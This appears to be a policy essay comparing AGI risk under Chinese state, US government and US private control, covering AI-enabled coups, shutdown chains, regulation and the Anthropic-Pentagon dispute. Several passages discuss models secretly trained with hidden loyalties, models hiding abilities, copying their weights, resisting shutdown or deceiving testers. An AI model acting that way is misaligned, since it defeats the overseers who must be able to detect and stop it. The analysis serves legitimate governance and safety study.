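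Other powerful people have reasons to resist. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that the strongest objection to her own view was that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose if a tiny group took all the power. A Chinese general, for example, has no reason to want an army that can operate without generals. But to organize resistance, he would have to say so to other generals, which is dangerous after the recent purges. Singh's coordination problem, which lets a small group of plotters seize power, also makes it hard for a majority to stop a leader who already has it.

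### Would a ruler trust the machine?

A ruler can't be sure that an AI system will stay loyal, any more than he can be sure of his bodyguards, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and reliably say what it will do in a new situation. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. One reason it gives is that people obey partly out of fear, but a government can't put a machine on trial or in prison. In human terms, it says, "machine loyalty" would be "no loyalty at all". It also predicts that AI will create many unemployed and resentful citizens.

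Chinese leaders seem cautious about AI. Shih cites a speech at Davos in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science and technology, spoke of the need to develop the brakes for AI along with AI itself. Shih thinks the party fears that somebody, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to usurp its power, and that it therefore wants to be able to stop everything if necessary.

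Caution would probably slow the automation of the army and the leader's guard. Davidson agrees that a president who knew his AI was unreliable would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. But he might wrongly believe it was reliable. His coup could then succeed, and the AI might later remove him too.

A ruler can't punish a machine, but this is less of a problem if he can retrain or delete it. He also only needs to trust AI more than he trusts the people it would replace. That may not be a high standard, since insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's table. A leader who has just purged his top generals might decide that a drone is safer than an officer he knows to be ambitious, even if the drone could have faults he doesn't know about.

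The ruler would still have to trust the people who built and ran the system. Perhaps 30 engineers could insert a hidden loyalty or quietly change who could give it orders. By the earlier calculation, if each has a 1% chance of refusing to join an unlawful plan, there is a 74% chance that all 30 would go along with it, whether the plan is the ruler's or someone else's.

China has already had a small example of officials misusing such a system. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their homes. Beijing intended the codes to control the virus, but in 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about a banking scandal. A leader who automated his security forces would have to worry that officials might misuse weapons in the same way.

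### What the ruler doesn't hear

Self-censorship and false reports from officials make surveillance less reliable and leave autocrats poorly informed about their own countries. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could solve this problem by letting a central government process vast amounts of information, turning a weakness of dictatorships into an advantage.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied that AI is more likely to make the problem worse. A model's output looks more objective than an official's report, even when both are based on the same false figures. Democracies have journalists, courts and opposition parties that can expose a model's mistakes. In an autocracy an error may last longer, because decisions based on it produce new data that seem to confirm it.

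*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, tested part of this argument with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. He found that years of self-censorship had left such models with little to learn from, so they were bad at predicting what people would say in a crisis. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved the model significantly.

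This is useful evidence about censorship, but it doesn't show that badly informed rulers lose power. The party has governed since 1949, through a famine that false harvest reports made much worse. Poor information may instead make a secure ruler more destructive. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a mathematical model of how this can happen. In the model, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. AI systems trained to obey could make this problem worse.

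China's zero-COVID policy shows how the public can sometimes correct a misinformed government. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 people protested in several cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions, partly because of the protests and partly because of economic strain. The police then detained some of the protesters. If AI had let the police prevent those protests, Beijing would have lost one of its clearest warnings that the policy was failing.

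Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that better AI will never remove this problem, because citizens and officials will keep adapting to the AI. They are probably right that no system can be perfect, but a ruler only needs to find the organisers of a serious challenge in time. A stronger system could help with that even if it often misjudged the public mood.

AGI might also reduce the distortion itself. It could check a province's reported output against satellite images and electricity use, and people may tell a chatbot things they would never post on Weibo. Chinese leaders already commission opinion polls that only officials may read. They could also keep an uncensored model for their own use, since the registration rules for chatbots don't cover internal systems. But engineers would have to train that model to tell Xi when he was wrong, and they might reasonably be afraid to.

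### Company founders and the party

Forethought lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In China, the party's control over companies makes such a coup much harder. Liang Wenfeng's votes at DeepSeek would probably protect him from the party no better than Jack Ma's did at Ant, and he would struggle to build a drone factory without local officials noticing. Competition also makes a coup harder, because no Chinese developer has abilities that all its rivals lack.

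Autocratic governments don't always prevent private challenges to their power. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, sent his fighters towards Moscow, then called off the march. The Russian state had let him build a private army because it was useful in Ukraine and Africa. The Chinese Communist Party has been far more careful about who controls armed force, and would probably not let anyone build a private army of robots.

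A hidden loyalty would be harder for the party to guard against. If the army ran its systems on a DeepSeek model, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody at the company had trained it to obey a secret command. The state's laboratories lag behind the companies, so the best inspectors might work for DeepSeek or its competitors. Officials could have a rival such as Alibaba inspect the model, but that would work only while the two companies remained rivals.

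Officials might instead take over the best model and restrict it to a small group in Beijing. That would prevent Liang from using it to seize power, but it would give Xi, or whoever controlled that group after him, the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

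## Would a state-run project be more or less prone to accidents and loss of control?

A small group in Beijing with sole use of the best model could also switch it off. That matters if the danger comes from the model itself, whether it makes a mistake or starts to resist the people running it. To stop it in time, someone has to notice the problem, a warning has to reach a person with authority, that person has to decide to act, and the shutdown has to work. State control probably makes a shutdown order easier to give and enforce, but it may also make the warning less likely to reach anyone who can give that order.

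### Would the party stop sooner?

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Victor Shih said he was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters could shut its systems down if necessary. He inferred this from China's major internet companies, which all have a team with that power. Because the party fears that somebody will use AI to seize its power, he also expects it to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping the system in an emergency.

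When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek act, Shih gave the example of a model that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. Censors can recognise that problem, but they might find nothing to object to in the output of a model that was hiding its abilities or copying its weights to another machine. The people with access to the off switch would need different skills to know when to shut down such a model.

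Shutting down a model also means shutting down every copy of it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. An order from Beijing could close DeepSeek's servers within minutes but would not stop copies running in São Paulo. A state project that kept its weights secret would avoid this problem unless somebody stole them.

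A single national project might also be under less pressure to hurry. A Chinese company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Having fewer projects could lower the total risk too. Suppose, using made-up figures, that five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one such accident is 9.6%. If a single project replaced all five, the country would be slightly safer even if that project had an 8% chance of an accident, four times that of any one company.

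A state-run project would reduce racing among Chinese developers only if it replaced the companies. If they carried on, the state would be adding a sixth competitor. The project would also still be racing American developers, and its engineers would have less reason than competitors do to look for faults in each other's models.

People who fear loss of control more than they fear the party sometimes take Shih's argument further and suggest that China would slow AI development sooner than the United States. They point out that Beijing has turned away Nvidia's chips even though Chinese companies were behind, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which makes AI less profitable. They find the party's obsession with its own power reassuring, because an AI system that nobody controls would threaten that power too.

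These examples show that Chinese leaders will accept slower progress to get something else they want, such as a domestic chip industry or less unrest. Neither decision was a response to a dangerous model. In the policy cycle that Singer and Sheehan found, Chinese leaders tend to loosen the rules when they feel behind, which suggests that they might be least cautious when caution matters most.

Xi would probably decide whether to halt a project. He could do so quickly, without lawsuits or shareholders to delay him, but if he wanted it to continue, no colleague would dare to object. Shih thinks the party will accept deaths or slower growth to avoid losing power. It might stop a model that threatened its rule but keep running one that endangered other people if that model strengthened its rule.

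### Would anyone tell Beijing?

An engineer who reports a serious fault in a state project embarrasses the manager who approved the work, and perhaps the minister who promised it to Xi. Both have a reason to describe the fault as minor or delay reporting it. If a warning has to pass through five people and each has an 80% chance of passing it on accurately, it reaches the top intact about one time in three.

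Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to order a correction. Tran notes that English-language evidence about feedback inside Chinese institutions is patchy, so outsiders may underestimate how much feedback there is. Chinese leaders do get bad news privately, for example through confidential reports that journalists at the state news agency Xinhua write for officials about problems the public never reads about. An engineer might be heard through a private channel but would risk prison by going to a newspaper, especially if the project was secret.

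The internet regulator would also find it hard to delay a national AGI project, because Xi chairs the party commission that oversees the regulator and would presumably be the project's most important backer. An inspector who wanted a delay would be asking Xi to accept that his own project was unsafe. Regulators can oppose a private company much more easily, as they did with Alibaba and Ant.

State targets could also make ordinary accidents more likely. A city official who will be judged on the AI+ plan's adoption targets has a reason to install an AI system at the waterworks before anyone has tested it properly.

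The nuclear accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is the usual example of a state that hid a danger from its own staff. On 26 April 1986 operators pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a badly run test. The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly increase the reaction as the rods went in, and the reactor exploded seconds later. Soviet engineers had discovered this flaw at another plant in 1983 but not fixed it, and the operators apparently didn't know how dangerous it was. Moscow acknowledged the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later.

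Chernobyl shows that secrecy can keep a known flaw from the people who most need to know, and that a safety mechanism can fail in the conditions that call for it. It doesn't show that state ownership causes such accidents. France's state-controlled power company has run dozens of reactors without a comparable disaster, while the Fukushima plant in Japan was owned by a private company, Tepco. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima accident partly on collusion between Tepco, the government and the regulators.

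The first weeks of COVID-19 are a closer precedent because they involve the Chinese party-state. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned former classmates about a new illness. China had built a computer system after the 2003 SARS epidemic that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. The New York Times reported that local officials had kept early cases out of it. The government confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

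Beijing's measures against COVID-19 were extremely powerful once it decided to use them, but Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated in *Nature* that acting a week earlier would have prevented about two-thirds of China's cases up to the end of February 2020. Many democracies with a free press also reacted slowly that spring, even though they could learn from China's experience, so the delay was not purely a result of dictatorship. Delays may be worse in a state AI project, because officials would have even more reason to hide a fault in a flagship programme than they had to hide an outbreak.

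### Public and private plants in America

Single disasters can't show whether public organisations are generally less safe. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private American facilities that do the same work under the same environmental laws. They used records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as facility size, state, earlier violations and local poverty.

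| Type of violation | How much more common at public facilities |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% |
| Serious breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% |
| Unsafe drinking water or inadequate treatment | 14% |
| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 29% |

These percentages are relative to the average rate. The absolute differences are small, at about one percentage point for each type of air violation.

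Public plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were also about 20% less likely to be fined. Other differences in punishment were small enough to be due to chance. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility in the air data, instead of just power plants and hospitals, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant.

They attribute the results to the different incentives of companies and public bodies. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A regulator can also threaten to close a company more credibly than it can threaten to close a public body such as the US Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental harm from its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption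 from Congress.

The same incentives would probably be stronger in a Chinese AGI project. The American regulators in the study could at least take a city to court. However, most of the violations were routine, and an organisation that files its water tests late is not necessarily more likely to cause a catastrophe. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky as saying that privatisation is "not the only solution", and mentions stronger incentives and help with compliance as alternatives.

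### Deaths at well-connected Chinese companies

A Chinese company can be close to officials without being state-owned. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) examines 1,332 worker deaths from 2008 to 2013 at publicly listed companies in dangerous industries such as coal, chemicals, metals and construction. It counts a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank.

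Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for size, industry and profitability, Fisman and Wang found that connections were associated with a death rate two to three times as high. The pattern also held within companies that gained or lost a connected executive, which makes it less likely that more dangerous mines explain the difference. Companies don't acquire connections at random, though, so something else may explain part of it.

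The most likely reason is that inspectors left connected companies alone. In years without a death, the media reported no major safety violations at connected companies, compared with a rate of nearly 5% at similar unconnected ones. That gap could be due to chance, but connected companies were also less likely to be fined for pollution. The protection seems to have ended once workers died. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell by about 8% relative to the shares of other companies that had a fatal accident.

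Fisman and Wang measured political connections rather than state ownership, and adjusting for the state's shareholding didn't change their result. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a state laboratory would be more dangerous than DeepSeek, but better evidence about what might happen if the party chose DeepSeek as a national champion and inspectors became afraid to annoy the company.

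The study also found that the Chinese state can reduce the problem. From 2005, many provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made officials' careers depend on meeting safety targets. Death rates fell afterwards, mainly at connected companies. Pollution fines at those companies fell too, which suggests they may have started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

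A rule tying officials' promotion to a safety target would be harder to write for AI. Provinces could set a target for deaths because deaths are fairly easy to count. A model's attempts to deceive its testers are harder to count, and an official whose promotion depended on having no such incidents could meet the target by not looking for them.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found that the profit motive can be compatible with safety. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Hausman compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the unsold ones over the same period.

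After they were sold, the reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers were exposed to less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman thinks both improvements came from better maintenance, because an owner in a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever the regulator shuts a plant down.

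Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated part of the analysis in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest conclusion is that the sales didn't make the reactors noticeably more dangerous.

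Most of the reactors in the study went from one kind of private owner to another, so it doesn't test public against private ownership, though it is often treated as if it does. The sellers were regulated, investor-owned utilities, according to Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019). Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. An AI company may lose little money if its model behaves strangely in a test, and no regulator routinely shuts down AI systems for unsafe behaviour the way nuclear regulators shut down reactors.

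Changes in management can also matter when the owner stays the same. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites research on Indian states that transferred their coal plants to separate state-owned companies, after which unplanned outages fell by 25%. Outages measure reliability rather than safety, but the result suggests that a badly run state project can improve under state ownership.

### What China's leaders and regulators ask for

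Chinese leaders do talk about keeping AI under control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety.

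Xi often says that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". "Controllable" can mean that people can stop the system, but Chinese officials also use it for technology that foreigners can't cut off, and a party leader may also have political control in mind. A censored chatbot running on Huawei chips would be controllable in the second and third senses even if nobody understood what it was doing.

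The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and discusses the danger that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for developers that ignore it. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new binding obligations for developers.

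The tests a chatbot must pass before release in China deal mainly with risks other than accidents and loss of control. The national standard lists 31 kinds of risk, on politics, discrimination, business misconduct, personal rights and unreliable answers. None covers a model that resists shutdown or helps someone make a virus. Guidance from February 2024 included an instruction to developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, but no method of testing for this. A state laboratory could skip even the pre-release tests for a model it used only internally.

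Officials have started to prepare for accidents. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines for classifying AI incidents by severity and responding to them. The committee's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads a new standards group and used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". One of his deputies comes from a police research institute. Zhou knows the subject well, but his state laboratory trains large models, so he is helping to write rules for his own organisation.

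Loss of control is still a low priority for many officials. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. After the July 2026 conference, Asia Society reported that the authorities were still mainly concerned with information security and content.

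It is also unclear who would handle an emergency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of testing frontier models or deciding whether to release them, and that China has a similar problem. China's internet regulator, several ministries, the police and the army all have some responsibility. Xi could settle a dispute between them, but only if he heard about it in time.

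### What Chinese developers publish

According to Asia Society, Chinese companies mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. Such a company has little reason to study loss of control when the rules barely cover it. Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving less compute for testing. That may be partly true, but a company needs hardly any compute to write down which results would stop a release.

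In May 2024 Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google and others in signing the Seoul commitments, promising to publish the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that more than a year later, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments.

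In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published safety grades that a panel of outside experts gave to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, the same as Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D-. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate Chinese developers that do safety work privately.

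Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and found gaps in their safeguards against misuse. Those tests provide little evidence about whether a model would resist being switched off, which is much harder to test.

The most thorough Chinese work on these risks has come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, and the laboratory tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as deceiving people, copying themselves and helping with biological weapons. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", although some reasoning models had reached the warning level for deception or self-copying. The laboratory appears to have published more about these dangers than DeepSeek has, but it has no leading commercial model whose release it would have to delay after a bad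 result.

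## Is private control in the United States safer?

Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grades from the Future of Life Institute's panel, but their safety plans consist mostly of promises to restrain themselves. If the head of either company insisted on releasing a dangerous model, many people could object, but only some of them could stop the release.

### Who can overrule the head of a US AI company?

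A board of directors can usually dismiss a chief executive, but at some companies the chief executive also controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him, just as DeepSeek's investors cannot outvote Liang. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at its parent company and could replace its chief executive.

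OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give this power to people with less to gain from it. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of the board, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Investors also have influence because frontier developers need so much money, but they may not use it for safety, since a delay costs investors money too.

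Staff can leave for a competitor or start one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its direction. Staff can also protest without leaving. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees objected. But their victory was temporary, since in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

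Journalists can embarrass a company into ending a practice. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within a week.

Legislators have done less. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Fines are limited to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that raises billions. Quartz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates for other laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still a proposal in July.

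Rival companies can check each other by finding faults in each other's models and taking each other's customers. This check is less reliable when a customer wants fewer safeguards, because a rival may be willing to sell a model with fewer.

### OpenAI's board and the attorneys general

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that was unlikely to go ahead without him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

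The directors may have been wrong to dismiss Altman. A law firm's review later found that they had acted within their authority but that his conduct did not require his removal. Either way, the board failed as a check on the chief executive, because it had a clear legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success with the same company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general oversee charities in their states and could have sued to block it. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. The restructuring went through that October on conditions that included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. Some critics still thought the non-profit had given up too much, since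 it kept only about 26% of the shares.

The attorneys general succeeded partly because they didn't need the support of OpenAI's staff or investors. Each also answers to their own state's voters, so neither Altman nor the president could dismiss them. China has no equivalent official, because its prosecutors answer to the party at every level.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An American developer can refuse the government too, though refusing can be expensive. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

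The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted those limits removed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The decision affects more than the department's own purchases, because it also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

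Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a California judge ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

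On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

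The Pentagon has a serious argument, since nobody elected Amodei to decide which lawful operations an army commanded by an elected president may carry out. Katsas's concern also resembles the fear of hidden loyalties in military AI, because a developer that can secretly change a model has some power over any army that depends on it. Amodei replied in February that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements without a warrant, for example, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

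The dispute is good evidence that private ownership gives more protection in the United States than in China. Amodei publicly refused the defense secretary, sued him and won one of the two cases, and he still runs Anthropic. Jack Ma lost control of Ant after criticising financial regulators in a speech. But Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the Pentagon. Within hours of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which it said contained similar limits. As long as at least one capable developer accepts the government's terms, another's refusal mainly affects which company gets the contract.

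### How else Washington directs developers

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Could the developer refuse? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Declares Claude a supply chain risk | No, but it could sue | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
| 2 June | Sets up government review of frontier models before release | Yes | Voluntary |
| June | Bars foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models | Apparently not | Over by September |
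| 29 September | Signs a safety accord with six companies | Yes | First deadlines fall on 31 December |

The June review partly restored a policy that President Trump had abolished in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Under the new order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies bargain over the rules in Washington, much as Chinese companies did over the October export controls.

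The bar on foreign access was much more forceful. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a post on a Dutch company's blog, recalls that the government had Claude Fable 5 pulled in June. Vonk wrote the post in September with the help of the model's successor, Fable 5.1, so Dutch users had access to a top Anthropic model again by then. China's October draft would let companies sell foreigners access to a restricted model through a website or app. Washington therefore briefly restricted foreign access more than Beijing has proposed to, and the model it restricted belonged to a private company.

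Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the September accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on the first firm dates. Each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

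A voluntary promise to this government may still be hard to break. The companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. The White House is also considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Informal pressure could make companies safer, but it could also help an administration get things from them that Congress never approved. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient, so much will depend on whether anyone outside the company and the White House sees the results.

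### Anthropic's six-week delay

People who doubt that a private company would ever choose to slow down usually point to competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some of the other largest AI companies supported the call.

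On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had acted on it. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees towards safety-related work, some of them from teams that make its models more capable, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

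No law required any of this, so the delay shows that a private company will sometimes accept a real disadvantage for safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may also gain from the delay, since a reputation for caution attracts some customers and staff.

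One company's delay helps the world much less than it hurts the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies would build a dangerous model in 12, 13 and 14 months. If the first company waits six weeks, the first dangerous model arrives only one month later, because the second company then finishes first. If the third company waits instead, the date doesn't change. The first two would both have to wait to delay it by the full six weeks, and American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to that.

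In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), Lifland (2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the US to pause and then try to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

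Amodei could restart the training run next week as freely as he delayed it. His decision is therefore better evidence about him and his company than about private control in general. Zuckerberg or Musk could make the opposite choice, and their shareholders could not outvote them.

### Would one project be safer than several?

The US government could end the competition between American developers by merging them. Forethought's rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

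Merging Western developers into one project would probably reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and the government could slow the companies through regulation without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, for example when a company publishes safety research to look more responsible than its rivals.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Suppose the US is eight months ahead, and pooling its companies' chips would extend this lead to twelve. The merged project could then spend four more months on safety and still finish first. But China might respond by merging its own companies, which could cut the lead back to eight months or less. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, as could a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. And if the government had justified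 the merger as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to stop the project when that mattered most.

A single project would probably be easier to guard against theft, since it would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to spend on them. But it would also give Chinese spies a stronger reason to try to steal from it. Forethought expects the better security to stop weaker thieves more reliably than it stops China.

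Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the merged project would have the skill to discover a hidden loyalty or the incentive to report it. The project would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have less access to them. It would also be closer to the president than several companies could be, because a president has limited time for each.

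Good rules could reduce these dangers. For instance, other companies might sell access to the project's models, and Congress could limit how the project uses its money. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board and protected channel for dissent would also help. Forethought objects that officials can reverse such rules, and that the people running an extremely powerful project might ignore them. Companies that compete for customers share their models because they need the income, so their sharing doesn't depend on a politician's goodwill. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good.

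The US government's actions in 2026 have kept the companies separate but given it more influence over all of them. The companies still compete, but they are less independent of the president. If all six began to accept whatever the task force asked for, the United States would have some of the disadvantages of a single project without the benefit of less racing.

### The check that matters most

The table lists the most important check on each risk under three kinds of control, and that check's main weakness. These choices are judgements, and several of the checks would also help with other risks.

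| Risk | Private control in the US | US government control | Chinese party-state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The developer can refuse to help, but a rival may agree | Courts can forbid it, but only after learning of it | Staff and good data are scarce, but better AI needs fewer staff |
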